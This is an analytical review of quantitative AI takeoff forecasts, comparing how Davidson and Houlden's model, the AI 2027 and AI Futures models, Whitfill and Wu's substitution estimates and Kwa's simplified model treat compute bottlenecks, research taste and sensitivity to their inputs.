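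Critics have objected that the range for the limits is far too narrow. One asked why the factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements in learning algorithms couldn't be 300, or three million. Known physical limits barely constrain the number. On this view, a Monte Carlo analysis makes the forecast look much better supported than it is, because the size of the explosion depends on an input for which there is almost no evidence.

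Davidson largely accepted the point about the range, agreeing that the real uncertainty was much wider and that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. He explained that he had asked various people how learning could become more efficient than a brain's and how large they guessed each gain would be, then had others review the figures. Because nobody knows how far away the limits are, he thought a model should give widely varying answers about the size of the explosion, and he did not see this as a flaw. He also argued that writing the assumptions down as equations lets other people replace them and see what changes.

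Another reader argued that the high end was not so extreme. The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 8 OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Davidson then raised the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 OOMs. The chance of three years of progress in one year hardly changed. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about 10 percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years of progress in four months went from almost nothing to about 10%. The objection therefore weakens the ten-year result, which depends partly on where Davidson and Houlden capped the range, but not the three-year result.

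Widening the range only at the top could also mislead, because more distant limits matter only if r stays high on the way to them. Davidson thinks his model may be too optimistic about this. If r starts at 4 and the limit is 15 OOMs away, the model keeps r above 1 for more than 11 OOMs. But r could fall below 1 after the first few OOMs, especially if progress comes to depend on experiments too large for the available chips. There is little historical evidence on this, since Epoch's studies of training efficiency at a fixed level of performance found no confirmed gains much larger than 2 OOMs.

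## 2025: can AI labour substitute for compute?

A software intelligence explosion would multiply research labour while the supply of chips stayed the same. The extra labour helps only as far as it can make up for the compute that researchers lack. Economists describe such trades with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, K and L are the two inputs, α sets their relative weights, and ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. At ρ = 1, the inputs are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, every doubling of L multiplies output by the same factor, however large L already is. Below 0, adding L alone cannot raise output past a ceiling, which is lower for lower values of ρ. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), so ρ = −0.5 gives σ ≈ 0.67 and ρ = 0 gives σ = 1.

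Takeoff models use this function to describe two kinds of substitution that people often confuse. One is how far plentiful work on automated tasks makes up for scarce work on the tasks that people still do. The other is how far research labour makes up for a shortage of compute for experiments. A good estimate of one elasticity would be only weak evidence about the other.

### While people still do some of the tasks

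In the Full Takeoff Model, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x), and by as much as 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ) if AI labour is unlimited. With half the tasks automated, output can rise to at most 2.8 times its original level if ρ is −2, 8 times if it is −0.5 and 64 times if it is −0.2. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, based on evidence he calls "weakly-relevant".

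These ceilings exaggerate the importance of ρ because they assume unlimited AI labour, and it takes more AI labour to get near the ceiling when the bottleneck is weaker. Tadepalli derives a formula for output with a limited amount of AI labour, which the table applies to a case with 100 times as much AI labour as human labour.

| Share of tasks automated | ρ = −2 | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
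| 20% | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 6.6 times | 12 times |
| 90% | 31 times | 73 times | 82 times |
| 99% | 101 times | 101 times | 101 times |

The choice of ρ matters most in the middle of takeoff. At 50% automation, the highest figure is more than four times the lowest. At 99%, the figures are the same, because people can keep up with the few tasks they have left and total labour sets the limit.

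This limits how much ρ can change the length of takeoff. Suppose the FLOP gap would take 8 years to cross without AI automation, and AI takes over tasks at an even rate while progress speeds up by the factors above. Going from 20% to 100% of tasks automated then takes 2.3 years if ρ is −2, 1.2 years if it is −0.5 and 0.7 years if it is −0.2. With unlimited AI labour, the range would be wider, from 2.3 years to 0.3. These figures leave out diminishing returns to research, which would lengthen all of them.

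Tadepalli shows that progress can keep accelerating despite a low elasticity between tasks, even if people always keep some of the work, as long as their share shrinks fast enough. To estimate how fast it shrinks, he uses METR's time horizon, the task length at which AI succeeds half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before.

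Tadepalli turns this into a ratio that must be above 1 for acceleration to last. The ratio is 3.45 at his central elasticity of 0.61. With his other inputs unchanged, it would be about 8 at an elasticity of 0.83, the top of his range, and still 1.35 at an elasticity of zero. That helps explain why the elasticity accounts for only 2% of the variance in whether an explosion happens in his model. But he takes the 0.61 from GATE, and he says nobody has estimated this elasticity for AI research. His model also leaves out compute for experiments.

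Once AI can do every cognitive task, the elasticity between automated and unautomated tasks no longer matters. Capital still limits output in the Full Takeoff Model, though, because neither people nor AI can do the work of machines and buildings. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise world output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, compute for experiments takes the place of capital, and ρ describes how much a fixed stock of chips limits what an unlimited supply of researchers can do.

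### The objection that chips would run short

Machine learning researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work. Once AI has made the best possible use of the available chips, more AI researchers would add little. Ideas also get harder to find, so each further gain would take more experiments than the last, and progress would slow.

Epoch AI argued that a software intelligence explosion would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute were 0.7. It borrowed that figure from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. In April 2025 Davidson replied in a research note for Forethought, where he converted the elasticity into a maximum speed for software progress. If labour and compute have equal weights, unlimited labour with today's compute makes progress 2^(−1/ρ) times as fast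 as today. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which gives a limit of about 6 times. Davidson understood that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit somewhere between 2 and 100 times.

He thinks a limit below 10 is implausible and one below 30 doubtful. He argues that with unlimited brilliant researchers, a lab could invent much better algorithms, design better experiments, run them at smaller scales, stop unpromising ones early and optimise all of its software. A washing machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He therefore concludes that ρ in AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This argument is his main reason for rejecting the manufacturing figures, and it rests on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers. He concedes that a sceptic could accept a low limit.

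His other arguments are mostly reasons to distrust the borrowed numbers. Economists usually measure what happens when the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. In the formula, doubling labour with fixed compute raises output by 41% if ρ is 0, 40% if it is −0.2 and 38% if it is −0.4, so data from such small changes can reveal little about ρ. Multiplying labour by 1,000 raises output 32-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold respectively.

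The economic estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In a survey by Lifland and Kokotajlo that Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best one. That improvement alone would reach the top speed implied by the manufacturing estimate.

Estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because businesses need time to find methods that suit a new balance of labour and capital. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in days or weeks. In principle they could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, though this would be hopelessly impractical. There may also be several ways to improve AI, such as better scaffolding (the software around a model) or better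 training data, and a shortage of compute would have to block all of them to stop progress.

Davidson tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance of a software intelligence explosion, meaning that effective training compute grows by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware.

### What lab spending reveals

The first direct estimate for AI research came from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They start from the growth law in which research effort raises software progress and harder ideas slow it, and make effort a constant-elasticity combination of labour and compute. With compute fixed, there are three cases:

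- If σ is above 1, an explosion requires only that the returns to software research (r) are above 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share must be above 1. If labour and compute each have half the weight, r must be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. A fixed team of people could then set off an explosion too, which they consider implausible.

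They estimated σ from how four labs (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between 2014 and 2024. σ is above 1 if a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads labs to use more than 10% more compute per employee. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much more of it that the estimate was 2.58. By this estimate, labour and compute are good substitutes.

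An alternative version counts experiments instead of raw compute. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best existing models, its cost rises as those models grow. By this measure, experiments have become more expensive relative to wages, but labs have not replaced them with researchers, so the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

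The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether labs need more compute or more experiments at the scale of their largest models. Whitfill and Wu's data can't show which. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, which leaves little for prices to explain. The regression accounts for 98% of the variation, but this is weak evidence that it describes research correctly.

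The assumed ratio may also be far off. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio would bias the results if the ratio changed over the decade, but not if it was off by a constant factor.

The finding that labour and compute are substitutes is also less secure than the estimate of 2.58 suggests. The estimated elasticity falls to 1.49 in data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They call the 0.89 result qualitatively similar, but an elasticity below 1 means that labour and compute are complements. An elasticity of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, which is inside the range that Davidson favours. The estimate based on frontier experiments stays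 near or below zero in every check.

In *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, a forum post on the same study, Whitfill and Wu lean towards the frontier version. They argue that adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate if raw compute were the right measure. They admit this reasoning is "far from airtight", because both versions could be wrong.

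History gives some reason to doubt an elasticity near zero. Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade. If progress depended strictly on such experiments, it should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did.

### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

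Commenters on the forum post found a gap in the argument that a σ below 1 prevents an explosion. If software becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If the efficiency gain also halves the compute each experiment needs, the lab can run twice as many experiments. Both inputs then grow together, so it no longer matters how well one replaces the other.

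Whitfill and Wu accepted this. If experiments and AI labour improve at different rates and the elasticity is low, the slower input limits progress, but an explosion still follows if the returns are high enough in both. The argument fails if experiments must grow with the largest models, because better software then enlarges both by the same proportion. A lab might avoid this problem by not training larger models for a while.

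A rough calculation shows how much it matters whether AI labour can substitute for compute. It uses Davidson and Houlden's median inputs: research labour rises 900-fold at full automation, the parallelisation exponent is 0.6, labour and compute have equal weights, and r is 1.2 after allowing for fixed compute. Software efficiency doubles every six months before full automation, and the calculation sets no limit on how far it can improve. Davidson and Houlden's own model in effect sets the substitution parameter, ρ, at 0.

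| ρ | Speed-up at full automation | r just afterwards | Time to gain 1 OOM | Time to gain 5 OOMs | Time to gain 5 OOMs if experiments get cheaper at the same rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 times | 1.2 | 2.4 months | 10 months | 3 months |
| −0.1 | 5.5 times | 0.8 | 3.9 months | 2.8 years | 4 months |
| −0.2 | 4.0 times | 0.5 | 5.9 months | 7 years | 6 months |
| −0.4 | 2.6 times | 0.15 | 10 months | 17 years | 9 months |

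If experiments keep needing as much compute, ρ can prevent progress from accelerating. The 900-fold jump uses up much of what labour can contribute, so each further doubling adds less, and r falls below 1 even at a ρ of −0.1. Across Davidson and Houlden's range for r, the chance that progress initially accelerates drops from 58% at a ρ of 0 to 40% at −0.1 and 18% at −0.2. At −0.4, no value in their range is high enough to produce this initial acceleration.

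Davidson expected values between −0.2 and 0 to make little difference in the early stages, which is only roughly true. The first OOM takes about two and a half times as long at −0.2 as at 0, but still less than six months, so there would be a sudden burst of progress in either case. The difference becomes large later, with 5 OOMs taking 10 months at 0 and 7 years at −0.2.

If every software gain reduces the compute that experiments need in the same proportion, r is 2.4 whatever the value of ρ, and progress accelerates in every row. The time to gain 5 OOMs then varies only threefold with the elasticity, from 3 months to 9. This assumption may be generous. Whitfill and Wu found it fairly reasonable, but a commenter on their post expected better software to help experiments less than it helps AI labour. One reason for doubt is that experiments may mostly use compute to train models, whereas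 AI labour mostly uses it to run them.

ρ also doesn't have to stay constant. Whitfill suggested that the elasticity might fall as an explosion proceeds, which would make progress accelerate for a while and then slow down.

### Newer evidence from 2026

By September 2026 the evidence was still mixed. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They also conclude that nobody knows whether this is the case. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scales, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small ones, and more research could improve the methods for doing this.

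*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with Cunningham and others, calls the pair's 2025 findings "inconclusive". Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem by estimating how much AI helps research now, without assuming a formula for how labour and compute combine. They measure capability with Epoch's index of benchmark results, where each extra point requires software that is about 15% more efficient. They put r at about 1, so each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared, though they think the figure has been rising.

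This avoids guessing ρ for the present but not for the future, because the elasticity determines how fast the 9% would shrink if AI labour outgrew the supply of compute. Labour's current share of research is a separate input and matters less, at least for dates, since varying it changes them only slightly in METR's simpler 2026 model.

Cunningham and colleagues propose that labs randomly vary how much labour and compute research teams get, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would help to estimate labour's present share, but a doubling can hardly distinguish a ρ of 0 from one of −0.4. With 100 times the labour, output would rise 10-fold if ρ were 0 and 4-fold if it were −0.4, so the difference would be obvious. No lab could hire that many people for an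 experiment, but it could use AI labour, which Cunningham and colleagues also suggest as a way to cut the cost.

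## December 2025: the AI Futures Model and research taste

The AI Futures Model, from December 2025, defines research taste as skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. With better taste, a lab that is short of compute can still speed up its research by choosing better experiments. This is the main route to a fast takeoff in the model.

The model replaced two simpler ones that the AI Futures Project had published in April 2025 alongside *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent about a year later. One of the older models forecast when AI would automate coding, and the other forecast how long it would then take to become superintelligent.

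### The AI 2027 models

AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* starts at the superhuman coder, an AI that can do the job of a lab's best coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. It then follows a series of milestones to superintelligence. For each step, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would take without AI's help and how many times faster AI would make the research. Eli Lifland, who worked on both models, gives an example with roughly remembered numbers in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. If people would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, the step takes three fifths of a year. The model left out growth in compute.

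Lifland took the speed-ups from rough calculations and surveys of researchers. He thinks the weakest part of the method is its estimates of how long each step would take without AI, because it is hard to know how to ask people about them. Yet the forecasters also derived the rate of diminishing returns from the estimate for the first step. With median inputs, that rate implied that each doubling of AI's boost to research would take about 70% as long as the one before.

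The best-known criticism concerned the other model, in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). Its simpler version extrapolates METR's time horizon, here at an 80% success rate, until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland gave about 45% weight to a constant doubling time and 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, n doublings on that curve take

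4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

The total stays below 45 months no matter how many doublings there are. A critic with a background in computational physics pointed out that the horizon therefore becomes infinite on the same date whatever its starting value. The table shows how long each curve takes before accounting for AI's help with research. The 15-minute start and the two required horizons come from the forecasters. The 15-nanosecond start comes from a test another reader ran on the published code.

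| Starting horizon | Horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

On the second curve, starting 60 billion times further back delays an AI's arrival by less than eight months. Nearly half the simulations used this curve, and the original version didn't vary the 10%. Lifland says he chose that figure because it seemed "roughly reasonable". In those simulations, the assumed shape and the first doubling time mattered far more than how capable AI already was.

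Lifland accepted some of the critic's points and changed the model, but he rejected the argument that such forecasts have little value. He still expects the curve to bend upwards, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. That is a good reason to expect a bend at some point, but it doesn't establish when. Lifland agrees that the timing rests on intuition, and thinks this is unavoidable until forecasters find a more widely accepted trend. The takeoff model had a similar weakness, since its 0.7 came from a single guess about how long people would take.

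### From coding to superintelligence

The new model simulates coding, research taste and self-improvement with one set of equations, and includes growth in compute.

**Automating coding.** This stage ends with the Automated Coder, which can replace a lab's entire coding staff. This is easier to reach than the superhuman coder, which had to match a staff in which every coder was as good as the best, worked 30 times as fast and had 30 copies. The program estimates how much effective compute the Automated Coder needs by extrapolating METR's time horizon as a function of effective compute rather than calendar time. Slower growth in compute therefore delays the Automated Coder.

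As effective compute grows, AI takes over more coding tasks and the lab can run experiments faster, but experiments also need chips. The median substitution parameter between coding labour and compute is −0.155, inside the range of −0.2 to 0 that Davidson favours for AI research. Lifland recalls that unlimited coding labour would make research about 15 times as fast. His 90% interval is 2 to about 200 times.

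The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, whose research taste matches that of the lab's best researcher. How long this takes depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is when the automated coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves. AI taste helps little at first because AI replaces only the researchers with the worst taste. Once AI has better taste than most of the staff, each improvement raises the quality of nearly all the lab's experiments.

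In the self-improvement stage, AI does all the research, and the simulation follows it to superintelligence and towards the limits of what software can achieve. In some runs this takes months. In others, self-improvement slows, and AI reaches superintelligence only after the lab gets more compute. The AI Futures Project says its method for translating research skill into general ability is very rough, so its estimates for the end of takeoff are less certain than those for milestones within AI research.

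Lifland expects that a very fast takeoff would come more from better research taste than from faster coding. A lab that could write any program instantly would still have to wait for its experiments to run. If its research taste became five times as good, it would get five times as much from each experiment on the same chips.

One reader objected that researchers acquire taste from experiments, rather than it being a general ability that grows with effective compute, and that it becomes outdated as the field moves on to new kinds of problems. If so, a shortage of compute would also slow the improvement of taste, and taste would compensate for less of the shortage than the model suggests.

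### When taste alone makes progress accelerate

If AI has automated all the research, and compute and coding no longer improve, better software still gives AI better research taste, which leads to better software. This loop follows the same kind of growth law as models of a software intelligence explosion, with taste as the research input. If taste rises in proportion to S^m, where S is software efficiency, progress accelerates when m exceeds β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of effective compute then improves taste by more than it raises the research effort needed for further progress. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

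Each doubling of AI's boost to research takes

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

times as long as the one before. The median values are 0.315 for β and 0.248 for m, which give a b of 1.21. The ratio m/β, here 0.79, plays the same part as the returns to software research in Davidson and Houlden's model.

Three quantities determine b:

- how much more value the best researchers get from each experiment than median researchers do
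- how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows
- how quickly new ideas get harder to find

In the model, the best researchers (the top 0.1%) have 3.7 times the research taste of the median researcher. With an m of 0.248, this implies that AI's taste rises from the median researcher's level to the best researchers' level over about 2.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute. The table changes one quantity at a time.

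| Change from the median values | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|
| None | 1.21 |
| The best researchers get 2 times as much value as the median, instead of 3.7 | 2.6 |
| They get 10 times as much | 0.82 |
| AI's taste needs 4.6 OOMs to cross the range, instead of 2.3 | 2.9 |
| It needs 1.15 OOMs | 0.78 |
| Ideas get harder to find twice as quickly | 2.9 |
| They get harder half as quickly | 0.78 |

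Doubling the speed at which taste improves has the same effect as halving β, because the formula depends only on their ratio. Which of the two ranks higher depends on how wide a range the modeller gives each, as with the gap and the speed in the toy model of takeoff time.

The median case is also close to the threshold. Progress would accelerate if the best researchers got more than 5.3 times as much from each experiment as the median, or if AI's taste crossed the range in less than 1.8 orders of magnitude. The evidence is too weak to rule out either.

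The forecasters estimated the gap in taste between researchers mostly from surveys, and the speed at which taste improves from how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other fields. Davidson had used similar evidence from board games to support slow takeoff, and such evidence has the same weakness here, because research taste may not improve like skill at other tasks. The forecasters set β by starting the simulation in the early 2010s and matching it to the progress that followed. This fits β to AI research itself, but the result still depends on the model's estimate of research effort in those years.

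Lifland says that the rate at which research taste improves is the most important input for a fast takeoff, and that almost nobody has studied it publicly. He suggests testing how well AI predicts experimental results, or how good its research ideas are.

The model also has to extend taste beyond the human range. Within that range, each standard deviation of skill multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.5, and a survey with twelve responses fits this pattern reasonably well. Extending the pattern to nine standard deviations above the median makes experiments about 50 times as valuable. The model limits taste, but no researcher has ever reached that level, so the pattern is untested there.

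### The simulated takeoffs

With Lifland's inputs, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last in the median case, so taste alone would not accelerate progress. Taste alone would accelerate it in 38% of simulations. In 17%, b is below 0.7, which makes the acceleration at least as strong as in the median case of the AI 2027 takeoff model.

These percentages describe what taste could do by itself. The simulated takeoffs also include growing compute and better coding, so they can be fast even when b is above 1. A rough calculation shows how much compute can add. Taste depends on effective compute, so larger training runs improve it even if software stays the same. If compute for training grows at a steady rate c, software growth eventually settles at

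c × m / (β − m),

or 3.7 times c with the median values. Labs that doubled their training compute every year would eventually improve their software about thirteenfold a year, until they approached its limits. More compute for experiments would raise this further.

Superintelligence arrives less than a year after the Automated Coder in 26% of simulations and less than three years after it in 43%. The median gap is about five years.

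Lifland's own forecast is faster than the simulation's. He raises the chance of a takeoff under one year from 26% to 30%, and under three years from 43% to 60%. His largest adjustment is for AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the simulation leaves out. These effects take longer than software improvements, so they matter most when taste alone doesn't produce an explosion. He also expects labs with a huge supply of AI labour to move into research that needs less compute.

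In the podcast, Lifland gives a median of two years and an 80th percentile of ten years or a little more. His adjustments cut the median by more than half, so his forecast depends heavily on factors outside the equations. Davidson's adjustments to his own simulation in 2023 widened the range but hardly moved the median. Lifland thinks unknown mistakes in the model would, on average, point to a slower takeoff, but he gives more weight to the reasons for a faster one.

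Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*, has a median takeoff estimate of about a year and a half, for reasons similar to Lifland's. He starts from a simulation with his own inputs and moves some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. He trusts the model less for takeoff than for dates, because so few people have studied how an intelligence explosion would work. In December 2025 he thought that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular inputs, and he expected little new evidence within a year. He wanted to examine, among other things, delays from steps that must happen one after another, whereas the model assumes that compute for experiments is the main limit.

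Subtracting one median date from another gives the wrong takeoff time. Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks are about three years apart, but his median time between them is only about 1.25 years. To see how this can happen, suppose the coder arrives in 3, 6 or 15 years and the next step takes 0.5, 1 or 5 years, with all nine combinations equally likely. The median date for the coder is 6 years away and the median date for the next milestone is 8 years away, although the median step takes 1 year. The long delays push the later median date back by more than the median step.

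### Why takeoff became slower than in AI 2027

Measured from the superhuman coder, the new model's median takeoff is longer than the old one's, although 38% of its simulations are at least as fast as the old median. (This 38% is separate from the share of runs in which taste alone accelerates progress.) Most of the change comes from the new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, a speed the old model never estimated directly. The other two inputs contribute less. The AI Futures Project had already estimated the gap between median and top researchers for the old model, and it considers its new value for the difficulty of finding ideas fairly favourable to fast takeoff.

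With the other parameters at their medians, the formula gives a b of 0.7 if AI's taste crosses the range from median to top researcher in about 0.9 OOMs of effective compute. The new estimate is that this takes 2.3 OOMs.

Adding compute growth has the opposite effect, because it shortens slow takeoffs. In the old model, a lab whose software progress was slowing had no other source of progress, so takeoffs tended to be either very fast or very slow. The AI Futures Project thinks its new model still gives too little probability to takeoffs under ten years, because it doesn't account for AI helping to make chips.

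The same revision moved the predicted start of takeoff back by about five years. With median inputs and a curve that bends upwards, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two years of the delay come from a smaller boost to research before the coder arrives. The old model treated a doubling of research speed as a permanent doubling of software progress, even though ideas get harder to find. New input values, slower growth in compute and staff, and the need for compute to run experiments each account for about one year. The AI Futures Project says better modelling changed its forecasts more than new data did.

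### Why early coders come with fast takeoffs

In 35% of the simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, b is below the old model's median, which means more acceleration. The share among all simulations is 17%.

Part of the link between early coding automation and fast takeoff comes from inputs that affect progress both before and after AI automates coding. If AI automates coding soon, doing so must have required relatively little compute and algorithmic progress. Lifland takes this as a sign that getting from there to superintelligence also requires relatively little. Some inputs also increase AI's effect on research in both periods.

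Part of the link is an assumption, because the forecasters specified that coding ability and research taste tend to improve quickly in the same runs. That correlation is plausible, since both depend on how much AI gains from more effective compute, but the simulations can't count as evidence for it.

The timing of a takeoff also affects its speed. Labs can't keep increasing their spending and staff at recent rates, so in the simulations compute grows more slowly in the 2030s, and a takeoff that starts late gets less help from new chips. Kokotajlo's doubts about this link are based on the size of the chip stock rather than its growth. He adds that the methods that first reach the threshold might use those chips inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for quick improvement.

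### Which inputs move the date and which move takeoff

The AI Futures Project published a basic sensitivity analysis of the model. The model's website has five main sliders for the inputs with the largest effects on the dates and on takeoff. Three inputs lead the analysis for the date of the Automated Coder:

- how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets
- how long a doubling takes at present
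- how long a time horizon the Automated Coder needs

For the time from there to superintelligence, one input leads: how quickly AI's research taste improves with effective compute.

Changing the first of the date inputs can move the automated coder's arrival from 2028 to 2050. With Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged, replacing the upward-bending curve with a constant rate delays the arrival by five years, to 2034. Also using the faster doubling time of about four months seen in recent models brings the date to 2030. METR built its simpler model partly because it considered the AI Futures Model too sensitive to the time horizon.

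Forecasters disagree widely about the horizon the coder needs. Kokotajlo asks whether a month would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. Lifland's central value is about 125 years, which Kokotajlo considers far too high. How much this disagreement matters depends on the shape of the horizon growth curve. In the AI 2027 example, raising the required horizon from 1.5 months to 10 years delays the coder by 2.4 years if the doubling time is constant, but by less than eight months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Varying one input at a time would miss this interaction.

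The time-horizon inputs also seem to affect takeoff. When a user made each horizon doubling as hard as the last, instead of 10% easier, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. A further test suggests that most of this increase comes from the coder's later arrival. One change to the curve put the coder in January 2040 and superintelligence four years and two months later. With the original curve and a present doubling time lengthened to 9.5 months, the coder arrived in December 2039 and takeoff lasted just as long. The model uses the time horizon only to set the effective compute that the coder needs, so different horizon inputs that lead to the same arrival date should give nearly the same takeoff.

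Besides the speed at which taste improves, several inputs can stretch the time from the coder to superintelligence beyond six and a half years when they take unfavourable values:

- the distance from the best human researcher to AI that matches top experts in virtually all fields
- the growth rate of software efficiency in 2024
- the gap in taste between median and top researchers
- how much research slows down with a tenth of the compute for experiments
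- how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour
- how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives

The limit with unlimited coding labour is on this list mostly because its range is wide, with the top about 100 times the bottom. Lifland expects coding to matter less and less as takeoff proceeds, but an input this uncertain can still have a large measured effect.

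## 2026: a simpler model and revised forecasts as tests of the inputs

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard to see which assumptions a given forecast depends on. In February 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR published a simplified version with eight. It estimates when AI will have automated 99% of AI research and development, starting from an assumed 25% to 50% in January 2026. It therefore covers the period from partial to nearly full automation, much like Davidson's 20-to-100% measure for research tasks, and ends well before superintelligence. Kwa leaves out research taste, the AI Futures Model's main route to a fast takeoff. He warns that if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his model predicts.

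### Two equations

The first equation is the growth law for software with compute added:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, S′ is how fast it rises, L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so the equation divides L by 1 − f. The exponents α and ζ set how strongly progress responds to labour and to compute. The higher β is, the faster software becomes harder to improve.

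The second equation turns capability into automation:

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × ln(CS/E)))

CS is effective compute, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks. Going from 50% to 73% automation requires multiplying effective compute by e^(1/v), which is 4.5 if 1/v is 1.5 and 67 if it is 4.2. A large 1/v therefore acts like a wide FLOP gap. Going from 37.5% automation, the middle of the assumed starting range, to 99% takes 3.3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute if 1/v is 1.5 and 9.3 if it is 4.2.

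Kwa deliberately made his assumptions conservative. He assumed that plentiful AI work on some tasks can't make up for scarce human work on others, that people always do a little of the work, and that automation never gets easier per unit of effective compute. These choices also rule out a software intelligence explosion. With staff and chips held constant, software progress could accelerate only if α × v were larger than β. The largest product his ranges allow is 0.35 × 0.67, or 0.23, and the smallest β is 0.3, so progress would slow down in every simulation.

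### What moves the date of 99% automation

Kwa calls his input values "basically educated guesses". He drew them independently from triangular distributions, in which the probability density peaks inside the range and falls linearly to zero at both ends. When the peak is in the middle, the variance is half that of a uniform distribution over the same range, so extreme values are rare and seldom occur together. Software efficiency initially grows fivefold a year. Staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, about twofold in 2030, and more slowly after that.

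The median simulation reaches 99% automation in late 2032. By 2035, most simulations have made software 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient.

In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, high values of β and 1/v delay the date most, and the other inputs have modest effects. Even so, a β of 0.9 gives a date in 2034, and 1/v has to be above 3.6 to push the date into 2036. The table shows the approximate size of each effect, calculated from his two equations with one input at an end of its range and the others in the middle, and rounded to the nearest half year.

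| Input and range | Years from January 2026 to 99% automation at the low value | At the high value |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed per step of automation, 1/v (1.5 to 4.2) | 3 | 12 |
| How fast software gets harder to improve, β (0.3 to 1) | 4 | 9.5 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (25% to 50%) | 8 | 6 |
| Combined returns to labour and compute, α + ζ (0.8 to 1) | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Labour's share of those returns (0.12 to 0.35) | 7 | 7 |

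All the simulations start with the same rate of software growth, so β affects that rate only as time passes. By January 2029, software improves more than 25-fold a year if β is 0.3 but only about 2.5-fold a year if β is 1.

The effect of 1/v depends heavily on the range assumed for it, which people dispute. Kwa notes that another researcher, David Rein, would put 1/v between 2.1 and 4.2. Raising the midpoint to match Rein's range would delay 99% automation by about a year.

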